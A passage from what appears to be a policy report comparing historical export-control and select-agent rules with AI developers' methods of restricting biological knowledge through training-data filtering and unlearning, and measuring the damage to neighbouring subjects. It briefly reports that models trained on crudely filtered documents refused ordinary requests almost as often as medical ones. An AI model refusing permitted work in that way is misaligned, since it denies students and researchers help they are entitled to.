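Liberalisation had begun in November 1996, when President Clinton ordered the transfer of non-military encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The new rules still required a licence before publication, and the district court struck them down too. The government loosened the limits on key length in stages, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most commercial encryption of any key length after a technical review, except to a few sanctioned countries. It is hard to say how much Bernstein's lawsuit contributed, since software companies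 had also lobbied for years against limits that their foreign competitors did not face.

Some of the harm appeared long after the rules had gone. Many programs kept the old export ciphers to stay compatible with older systems. In 2015 Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues described Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a flaw that let an attacker make a modern browser and a website fall back on export-grade encryption. They found that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular still supported the weak option. FREAK, a similar flaw disclosed earlier that year, affected more servers. Browser makers responded to Logjam by refusing the short keys.

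A rule intended to keep strong encryption from foreigners was still making Americans less secure 15 years after its repeal. Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the weak ciphers at any time after 2000. Outsiders cannot weigh this harm against the benefit, because any intelligence the limits preserved is secret.

Weakened versions of AI models could have similar lasting effects in some circumstances. If a developer removes knowledge from a model and then publishes its weights, it cannot later repair the copies that others have built into their products. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch off a fallback to a weakened version at any time.

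### Laboratory rules for listed pathogens

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria from a culture collection by pretending to run a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having them, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. As Morse (2015) recounts in *Pathogen Security*, Congress then ordered a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, known as select agents, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving them. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. New laws in 2001 and 2002 extended the rules to anyone who possessed a listed agent, and added background checks and security requirements.

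The government wanted to keep terrorists and criminals from getting pathogens out of laboratories. Lab safety experts had predicted that 200 to 250 laboratories might have to comply with its rules, but the government counted 1,653 with listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) reports that the list grew from 46 entries to 79 by 2008, although Morse counts 42 at the start. For years the same controls applied to every entry, however dangerous it was. Many of the agents also occur in nature, so laboratory rules could give only limited protection against them.

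Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, counting papers, authors and collaborations. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list, as a control. They also compared the number of papers with American research funding. Morse gives the figures, and the last column is calculated from them.

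| Organism | On the list | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unlisted bacterium also became more expensive. If the cost of a paper on anthrax or Ebola would have risen by the same factor without the new laws, the laws multiplied that cost by about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

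But this assumption is doubtful. Funding for research on select agents rose sharply after 2001, and a sudden increase can reduce the number of papers per dollar because new groups need time and equipment before they publish. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research the money paid for, or for the cost of animals and of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities were also charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. The study cannot separate these causes because it covered only two listed organisms and one control.

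Interviews make it plausible that the rules caused part of the increase. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers told Elizabeth Casman, a co-author of the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They also had to spend research money on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at an Army laboratory, said that clearance for high-containment work took her about a month in 1998 but took new staff six to nine months by 2010. The Army adds its own rules, so her case is probably worse than most.

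Dias and colleagues found more papers and more new authors in the field after 2002, and work spread to more institutions. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen among *Klebsiella* researchers. American co-authorship with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in the part of anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This work was further from the danger that the laws addressed, so the laws may have discouraged related research they did not directly cover, though the paper's abstract does not establish the cause.

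No one knows whether the rules have prevented an attack. Laboratories filed 727 reports of lost or released agents between 2004 and 2010 and none of theft, but theft may have been rare even without the rules. The spores in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, which suggests that people who already have permission may be the danger. Wells and colleagues note that there is no mechanism for evaluating whether the rules reduce risk.

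Most scientists in the field do not want to abolish the controls. In one survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. In other surveys, scientists complained mostly about cost, delay and obstacles to collaboration.

The government eased the problem by sorting the listed agents by risk. In 2010 President Obama ordered the agencies to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate mass harm and to consider shortening the list. The agencies put 13 agents in a top tier with stricter security and cut the list to 66. The change addressed the complaint that researchers working with less dangerous organisms faced the same controls as those working with the most dangerous ones.

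### How items leave a list

An exporter who is unsure which list covers a product can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling. If the department decides that the product is not on the munitions list, the exporter can sell it under the civil rules. A ruling gives certainty, and one company told BIS that it switched to parts with favourable rulings in its products to avoid munitions licences. But each ruling covers a particular item and doesn't change the list's wording. A later rule can also override it. When the State Department put satellites on the munitions list in 1999, it said it would contact people whose earlier rulings were affected.

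The law requires a review of the select agents at least every two years, and agents are sometimes removed. Morse's list of 2015 includes three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and people, but the list that Wells and colleagues reproduce from March 2025 does not. Wells and colleagues found no public criteria for removing an agent or moving it out of the top tier, so researchers have no published standard for what evidence to produce. They call the result a "regulatory one-way street". That is too strong for the list as a whole, but the top tier has changed only twice since its creation, and both changes were additions.

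A control list can also be too narrow. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, criticises the select-agent rules for failing to cover some synthetic genetic material of concern. A list of names can burden research on a fairly harmless organism while missing a newer danger.

The broadest method is to rewrite the categories. In the export control reform that began in August 2009, officials re-examined thousands of dual-use technologies. For space equipment, they identified 16 critical technologies that would remain on the munitions list and moved many other items to the civil one. Instead of starting from a whole category, as the 1999 rule had, they judged which items within it were sensitive enough to justify the stricter controls. This takes more technical work, and officials have to repeat it as technology changes. In the 2007 survey, almost 60% of the industry's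 recommendations were to update the lists more often.

### Lists and model restrictions

AI developers have some of the same incentives as licensing officials. A model that helped with an attack would make international news, while a student who gets no answer about viruses usually tells nobody. Unlike officials, developers lose customers when their models refuse too much, and they can change a classifier without waiting for Congress. If somebody is looking for mistakes, there is less reason for a mistaken restriction to last 15 years.

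Of the three cases, the select-agent rules are the closest in subject, but they restrict possession of organisms and leave people free to read and talk about them. Restricting a model's answers affects many more people, including students who will never enter a laboratory. It burdens each of them less, since they don't have to pay for physical security and can often find the information elsewhere. The increase in cost per paper for anthrax research therefore can't be used to estimate how much blocking a subject would hinder biologists who use AI.

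The three cases also do not prove that narrow restrictions are better. Researchers measured lost sales, weak websites and expensive papers, but nobody measured the missile improvements, hidden messages or attacks that the controls may have prevented. Even a small reduction in the probability of a pandemic could justify losses as large as those the satellite companies reported. There is a stronger case for making broad restrictions easy to correct. A developer that blocks a subject as a precaution can record the danger it has in mind and the test result that would lead it to reopen the subject. Researchers who work with select agents still have no such published standard.

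## Filtering related material out of training data

Filtering the training data is the restriction that a developer can least easily correct. It takes place before the model exists, usually in four steps:

1. Someone labels texts, or single words in them, according to whether they belong to the unwanted subject.
2. The developer removes whatever carries the unwanted label.
3. It trains a model on the rest.
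4. It compares this model with one trained on everything, to see what the filter has cost.

The comparison needs a forget set, which covers what the model should lose, and a retain set, which covers what it should keep.

If the comparison shows that the boundary was in the wrong place, a developer using a classifier that screens questions could change a setting and try again the same day. Filtering training data affects weights throughout the model, so moving the filter's boundary means training again. Each full training run in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took about five days on 128 high-end processors, and the models were small by commercial standards. A filter that was too wide is easier to fix than one that was too narrow, because the developer can resume training on the missing text. Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude in *Shaping capabilities with token-level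 data filtering* that this would be reasonably efficient. If the filter was too narrow, the developer has to remove knowledge from a finished model, which can damage what it knows about nearby subjects.

### WMDP-Bio

Researchers can hardly publish a test of how to make biological weapons, so many use WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that subject experts wrote about related but harmless knowledge. One question is which viral vector (a virus adapted to deliver genes) transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapists need to know the answer too. A filter that lowers the WMDP-Bio score has therefore removed related knowledge, and the score can't show whether a narrower filter would have been enough to keep out the core weapons knowledge.

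The benchmark also comes with a forget set of 24,453 scientific papers and a retain set of 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used both to build their filters.

Raw scores on WMDP-Bio overstate what a model knows. Guessing at random gets 25% of the questions right, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the answer choices without the questions, and all three still chose correctly for 405 questions. Removing those left 868 harder questions. The researchers also made a version in which a model rates each of the four answers separately, without seeing the others.

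### A keyword list and a classifier

The models in *Deep Ignorance* have 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They trained on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked examples.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers in the forget set, and flags any document that contains at least two of them. A classifier then selects which flagged documents to remove. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the final part. The weak filter works the same way in the main part but uses the classifier in the final part, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed documents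 with flagged documents that the classifier had not selected for removal.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without the guessable questions | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

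On the multiple-choice versions, each filter removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When the models had to rate the answers separately, most or all of the advantage disappeared. The strong filter removed nearly twice as many documents from the final part of training as the weak one, yet it worked only slightly better on two versions of the test and slightly worse on the third. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of 57 subjects, by 1.7 points, while the weak filter barely lowered it. Differences this small could be due to chance, but they give little reason to leave out the classifier.

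O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent loss in subjects outside biology. They also tested the models on high-school and college biology to see whether they retained harmless biology knowledge, and describe the effects on this and other general measures as minor. They left virology and medical genomics out of the biology score because these subjects overlap so much with WMDP-Bio. But a wide filter would harm students and researchers most in those two subjects, so the score leaves out much of the likely harm.

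The weak filter removed many documents as a safety margin. Its classifier scores each document between 0 and 1, and the researchers removed anything above 0.0105. In another version, they set the cut-off at 0.5, and the filter removed 2.02% of the final documents instead of 4.96%. The lower cut-off therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the removals.

Some of the removed documents had nothing to do with biology. A random sample included an encyclopedia article on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 had cut short, a news report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. Other documents were closer to the subject but still look harmless, such as a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease.

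The keyword list alone was less precise. It caught 98% of the target documents in a test collection, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were target documents. Over a third of the test collection was target material, a much larger share than ordinary web text probably contains. The researchers did not measure precision on the real training data, but they think false positives are common there.

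Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using text it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of forget-set papers. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well when the relevant abstract was in the conversation. This matters more now that models routinely search the web. The researchers argue that the uplift is limited because anyone who can reach a text through a search tool could also read it without the model. However, a model can also explain the text it finds. A filtered model may still be worse at identifying which paper to look for.

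A developer could make use of this weakness by keeping dual-use material in a separate library and connecting the model to it only for vetted users.

### Removing neighbouring subjects as well

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared a narrow filter directly with a wide one, though on a much smaller scale. They trained models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, whose classification service assigns topics to articles. The narrow filter removed only biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the text. The wide one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other categories most likely to contain biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones spent more of their training on the remaining subjects.

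The wide filter weakened performance in biology more than the narrow one did, as expected if medical and chemical articles teach some biology. Both filtered models predicted text about culture, geography and history slightly better than the unfiltered model, because they were trained more on those subjects. Even the narrow filter made predictions somewhat worse in medicine, chemistry and environment, and the wide filter made them disproportionately worse.

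Which filter looks better therefore depends on the subjects in the retain set. If it includes only history and geography, the wide filter is better because it removes more biology without any loss in those subjects. If it also includes medicine and chemistry, the narrow filter is better because it removes more biology for a given loss in those two subjects. The wide filter was also only slightly more durable. A model needed about 92 million tokens of biology to relearn the subject after the wide filter and 85 million after the narrow one.

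Shilov and colleagues also tried a method that avoids choosing between the two filters. It confines biology to a small part of the network, which the developer later deletes. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, components that relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the layer's other main component. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved part.
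- A tenth of the other text passes through the network with the reserved part switched off, so that the model learns to work without it.
- The remaining text trains the whole network in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, and most of what the model knew about biology goes with them.

The method's advantage over filtering is that it handles unlabelled biology better, such as a paragraph on cells in a medical article. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, training on such passages tends to change mainly that part too. The researchers measured this in a separate experiment with children's stories in English and Spanish, where they tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of it unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on less than 1% of the unlabelled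 Spanish text.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology than the wide filter and kept more of medicine, chemistry and environment. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge, by the equivalent of about 5 or 6% of the computing. But models of this size are too weak for WMDP-Bio, so Shilov and colleagues could measure only how well the models predicted text. Biology also probably makes up a larger share of Wikipedia than dangerous material does of a real training set.

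Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, including one for virology and one for cybersecurity. They point out that with ordinary filtering, each combination of permitted subjects needs its own training run. Their method produced five combinations from a single run, and a developer could offer those with more subjects to vetted users. This might also serve those users better than adding the material later, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models may learn less from material added after the main training.

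The modules let a developer adjust restrictions after training, but only by the categories it defined beforehand. A developer with one virology module can switch all of virology on or off, but can't decide a year later to release vaccine production and withhold the rest.

### Filtering words instead of documents

When a label applies to a whole document, a filter can't separate the harmless parts from the rest. For example, an article on indoor farming may mention salmonella in one sentence. Removing the article also removes its information about farming, while keeping it teaches the model a little about disease. Such fragments can add up, as they did for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

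Rathi and Radford therefore labelled individual tokens, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" may mean a computer virus. Training either leaves the labelled tokens in the text without teaching the model to predict them, or replaces them with a blank placeholder.

They tested the idea on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the training text. When the two methods reduced medical ability equally, filtering words consistently left the model better at biology than filtering documents did.

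Their best-known result comes from a model with 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would need only about one-thirtieth of the computing used by the document-filtered model to predict medical text equally badly. For word filtering with placeholders, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth. These are the 30-fold and 7,000-fold slowdowns in learning medicine. Because each further improvement in prediction takes more computing than the last, a 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less. In multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Word filtering slightly reduced the biology score and had no visible effect on other sciences.

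In a newer comparison, the damage to biology knowledge looks larger. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also filtered out medical text and measured the effect on biology knowledge, in models with up to about a billion parameters. They measured loss, which rises as a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. At the largest size, document filtering and word filtering each removed a fifth of the text. Document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions, and word filtering raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. Word filtering therefore removed much more medical knowledge, but it also removed proportionately more biology knowledge, since both methods raised medical loss about three times as much as biology loss.

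This does not refute Rathi and Radford, who varied the strength of each filter and compared the filters at points where they did equal damage to the model's performance on medicine. Glarou and Jaggi used only one strength for each filter at a given size. They also scored answers to questions, while Rathi and Radford scored predictions of scientific text. Still, a developer can't assume that filtering by labelling words will preserve a model's knowledge of the neighbouring subject.

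Their own method filters documents and also pauses training at regular intervals to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In the largest model, this raised medical loss by 4.09 and biology loss by only 0.59, a better tradeoff than either filter achieved. This may be because filtering relies on guessing what each text teaches, while this method acts directly on what the model has learned.

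A filter also has to be wider when its labels are less accurate. When Rathi and Radford added random mistakes to good labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, since a large model can learn the permitted subjects from what remains, but the more aggressive filters lowered performance overall.

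Crude filtering may even lead models to refuse ordinary requests later. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

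### Boundaries drawn by taxonomy

Developers of models for DNA and proteins can draw a simpler boundary, because biologists have already sorted the sequences by organism. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from across the living world, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi), and didn't have to judge what each sequence might be useful for. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evo 2 then performed poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans, as intended. The boundary also covers viruses that infect only crops or livestock, so plant and veterinary scientists lose some of the model's help.

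*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) tested how wide such a boundary needs to be. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries in the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter did only 1.6 times as much damage to predictions about viral proteins as the narrowest, though it removed about 42 times as many entries. Predictions about other proteins hardly changed under either filter.

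Excluding only some virus families from the training data mainly affected the models' performance on those families, so the models did not make up the loss from related ones. This favours a narrow boundary, since one worry about narrow filters is that a model will work out what was removed from the related material that remains. But the result concerns protein sequences and may not apply to a language model that can reason about what it has read.

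The protection was also uneven. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, filtering clearly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations for only one family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. It had almost no effect for the family that includes influenza. Filtering by taxonomic group can therefore give much more protection for some virus families than for others.

Maiwald and colleagues count any drop in performance on viral proteins as success and measure harm on non-viral ones. Vaccine designers work on viral proteins, so harm to their work is counted as success. The experiment shows that a wide exclusion does little harm to people who don't study viruses.

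It also shows that exclusion gives little lasting protection once a developer publishes the weights, because further training on the excluded sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing. This result supports controlling the data itself. Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling newly created data using five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL).

| Level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
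| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and virulence, for families likely to infect humans |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with such traits enhanced, for families likely to cause human pandemics |

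The lowest level would carry no restrictions, and controls would tighten at each level above it. For especially sensitive data, approved researchers would run their programs inside a secure computing environment and take away only results that someone had checked. The data excluded from Evo 2's training corresponds to BDL-1, the mildest of the restricted levels, so by this scheme its developers excluded a broad range of data.

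The select-agent list names organisms, while these levels depend on what a model could learn from the data, so two datasets about the same virus can fall under different rules. Under the proposal, officials should also lift the controls on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly then has large benefits for public health.

Bloomfield and colleagues based the upper levels on the assumption that measurements of how a virus behaves will matter more than its genetic sequence, because behaviour is hard to predict from sequence alone. This assumption may turn out to be wrong, and they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences only. If those models keep improving, the strictest controls will cover the wrong data, and the researchers say they would have to revise the scheme.

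### From small models to frontier models

All these models are far smaller than the ones people worry about, so it matters how the effect of filtering changes with size. The trend seems encouraging at first. Rathi and Radford, Maiwald and colleagues, and Roland and colleagues, who tested models with up to 5 billion parameters, all found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as models grow.

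Filtered models can still improve as they get larger, even while the gap between them and unfiltered models widens. In the protein experiments, larger filtered models became better at predicting the effects of viral mutations, with about 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models showed. The danger depends on what a model can do, and a large filtered model may be more capable in the restricted subject than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford warn that the gap could start to narrow, because a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, or from search results.

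The measurements are also indirect. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and the other experiments tested medicine, general biology or proteins. None of them tested whether a filtered model helps a person less in a laboratory, and none surveyed working virologists or vaccine developers about how much help they had lost. Both the safety benefit of filtering and the loss to these researchers therefore remain uncertain.

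Developers could supply some of the missing evidence from their own models. Several have said that they filter harmful content out of training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they judged the result.

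## Removing knowledge after training and the damage to nearby subjects

A developer that finds unwanted knowledge in a finished model can try to remove it by training the model further, which researchers call unlearning. This is much faster than training a new model on filtered data. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *RA²* that one common unlearning method took about a minute and a half on a model with 7 billion parameters, while O'Brien and colleagues needed about five days to train each of their filtered models, which were about the same size. If the boundary between what to remove and what to keep is in the wrong place, the developer can go back to the original weights and try again.

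Unlearning raises the model's loss on the forget set and tries to keep it low on the retain set. A simple version looks for weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

loss on the retain set − λ × loss on the forget set

The number λ sets how much the developer favours forgetting over keeping. A cruder method, gradient ascent, drops the first term and only raises the loss on the forget set. Another common method, RMU, works on activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. It trains the model until forget-set texts produce scrambled activations at one layer, while retain-set texts produce almost the same activations as before.

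### What a general retain set misses

All these methods change weights that many subjects share, and the retain set protects only the subjects it covers. If the forget set is about virology and the retain set is general text, immunology and vaccine production may be in neither, so nothing in the training corrects the damage to them. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) describe such knowledge as "left undefended" in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. When they made small models unlearn biology, the damage was greater in the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and environment than in distant ones.

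A general test can easily miss damage to nearby subjects. If unlearning lowered a model's scores by 20 points in three of MMLU's 57 subjects and left the rest unchanged, the average across subjects, weighted equally, would fall by only about one point.

Ling and colleagues found that the damage can also depend on the surrounding conversation. When they asked which pigment makes plants green, a model that had been through RMU correctly answered chlorophyll, but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a preface with words such as "biosecurity". In a larger test, they placed a question on hazardous knowledge before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the second answer. The original model got 55.9% right and the RMU model 29.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When the MMLU questions were asked alone, the RMU model scored less than two points below the original. Virologists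 often use words like "biosecurity", so they would run into this damage much more often than the score on MMLU alone suggests.

### RippleBench

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage changes with distance from the target. For any topic c, let A(c) be the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, and A′(c) the share after unlearning. The ripple effect at distance x is then the average loss of accuracy:

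R(x) = average of [A(c) − A′(c)] over all topics c at distance x from the target

For a good method, R(x) should be large close to the target and almost zero far away. Rinberg and colleagues do not say how fast it should fall in between, because that depends on how much related knowledge the developer wants to remove.

The test starts from 584 seed topics, which a language model produced by identifying the Wikipedia topic behind each WMDP-Bio question. For each seed topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 closest Wikipedia articles, and an article's rank served as its distance from the topic. The language model then extracted facts from the articles and turned them into 352,961 multiple-choice questions.

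For the influenza B virus, the first ten articles include other flu viruses. Rhinoviruses, which cause colds, appear between ranks 50 and 100, herd immunity between 250 and 500, and lists of films after that. Rank is only a rough measure of relatedness, because an article at rank 400 may still be closely related to influenza, while an obscure subject can run out of related articles by rank 50. Rinberg and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two topics was closer to a seed topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one topic was in the top ten and the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The overall shape of the curves is therefore more reliable than the value at any particular rank.

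Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With every method, accuracy fell most near the target and less farther away, but some loss remained beyond rank 50. The two most aggressive methods cut accuracy near the target by more than a quarter and caused lasting losses at all distances. Two gentler methods left distant topics almost untouched but removed less knowledge near the target. One method produced nearly the same curve in four model families, which suggests that the spread of damage depends more on the method than on the model.

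Accuracy fell much further on the WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about almost the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular examples and leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. But part of the gap may arise because experts wrote the WMDP-Bio questions, while the new ones test facts from an encyclopedia. A model that had lost specialist detail and kept general knowledge would show a similar gap, and losing only that detail would be a good result for a developer who wants a narrow restriction. The gap is also smaller when the researchers measure distance by the similarity of the texts instead of by rank. Even so, a low WMDP-Bio score is poor evidence that a model has lost the subject, and a method can damage neighbouring topics while leaving much of its target intact.

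### PreUnlearn

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) compared the damage to the target texts, other texts on the same subject, and texts on different subjects. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They ran three unlearning methods on two models, starting afresh for each forget set.

Their main measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts each word about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They divide the perplexity after unlearning by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no damage. The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages to check whether higher perplexity meant fewer correct answers. The table gives the results for gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B. The question test has separate perplexity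 ratios, which are slightly lower.

| Texts | Perplexity ratio, main measurement | Perplexity ratio, question test | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5.20 | 4.97 | 9.3 |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 3.49 | 3.6 |
| Different subjects | 2.42 | 2.31 | 2.9 |

Su and colleagues also define a damage ratio, which compares the harm to other texts with the harm to the target:

damage ratio = log(perplexity ratio of the other texts) ÷ log(perplexity ratio of the target)

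The logarithm of a perplexity ratio is the rise in loss, so the formula divides one rise in loss by another. A result of 0 means that the other texts escaped damage, and 1 means that they suffered as much as the target. With the figures from the main measurement:

- Same subject: log 3.80 ÷ log 5.20 = 1.335 ÷ 1.649 = 0.81
- Different subjects: log 2.42 ÷ log 5.20 = 0.884 ÷ 1.649 = 0.54

These results are approximate, since Su and colleagues apply the formula to individual pairs of text sets and not to averages. They also look worse than the drops in accuracy. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target texts, 3.6 points (39% as much) on texts on the same subject, and almost three points (31% as much) on texts on different subjects. Accuracy is closer to what users care about, but even by that measure the trade-off is bad, because the model still answered 52.1% of the questions about the target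 correctly, down from 61.4%, and did worse on subjects that nobody wanted to remove.

Gradient ascent has no retain set to limit the damage, so it is close to a worst case. On the other model, Qwen2.5 7B, it raised the target's perplexity almost 13-fold. The other two methods never raised it more than 1.65-fold on either model, but a smaller rise also means less forgetting. In all six combinations of model and method, the average damage was greatest for the target and smallest for the different subjects. The damage also varied with the choice of passages, even with the same method and settings.

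Because the damage varies, Su and colleagues tried to predict it before any unlearning takes place. They fitted statistical models to 80 measurable properties of the texts. The most useful property was the distance in meaning between the forget set and the other texts, measured by software that represents each text as a point. The accuracy of the predictions is unclear. For subjects that the statistical models had not seen, the paper reports rank correlations of up to 0.93 between predicted and actual damage, but a separate analysis of Llama with the same procedure gives only 0.54 to 0.59. The predictor also needs data from many earlier unlearning runs, but it could still help a developer choose which of several possible boundaries to test first.

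*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same link between closeness and damage, and proposes reducing the damage by drawing examples for the retain set more often from the forget set's near neighbours. A developer who does this for a dangerous subject first has to decide which neighbours are safe enough to protect.

### Working out erased facts from related ones

Preserving related knowledge can defeat the purpose of removal, because a model may use it to reconstruct what was removed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, give the example of a model that forgets that a patient named John has diabetes. If it still knows that John needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes, it can infer the diagnosis.

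They tested this with invented facts about 12 fictional people. They taught a model the target facts and a set of related ones, then had it unlearn only the targets. This model forgot the targets less thoroughly than one that had never learned the related facts. Unlearning both sets together improved forgetting and reduced the model's general usefulness only slightly more.

Unlearning a fact also weakens related facts, because they depend on similar weights. Developers rarely have a complete list of these related facts, so *UIPE* uses this effect to remove more of them. It takes the weight change from unlearning and extends it further in the same direction. RippleBench would count much of this loss as harm.

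Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to be more selective. They tested their method on the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny are siblings, for example, can work it out from their parents. The method searches a model for chains of facts that lead to the fact being removed and discards those that do not support it. It then looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every remaining chain. Facts that the model holds with more confidence have a higher weight.

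They compared three forget sets for 100 target facts. The table shows the results for one unlearning method that uses a retain set. The first score for each model runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far unlearning weakened the chains. The second is the share of nearby facts outside the chains for which the model's answer stayed the same.

| Facts removed | Gemma 4 31B: chains weakened | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen3.5 27B: chains weakened | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged |
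|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut achieved most of the forgetting and left most of the nearby facts intact. On Gemma, it left the nearby facts intact but also left many chains usable. Removing all the supporting facts from Gemma changed four-fifths of its answers about nearby facts, yet its MMLU score fell only from 76.0% to 74.8%. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

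The approach may not transfer well to weapons. Family relationships form short, clear chains, while dangerous biological work involves procedures and judgement that are hard to break into single facts. Forgetting also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a scientific subject contains many more than 200 facts.

### Separating harmful uses from harmless ones

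Some researchers have changed the goal of unlearning to preventing harmful uses of a concept while keeping the concept itself. *ConceptGuard* (2026) tests for this with pairs of harmful and harmless uses of the same concept. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used these pairs to develop a method that directly protects the harmless uses.

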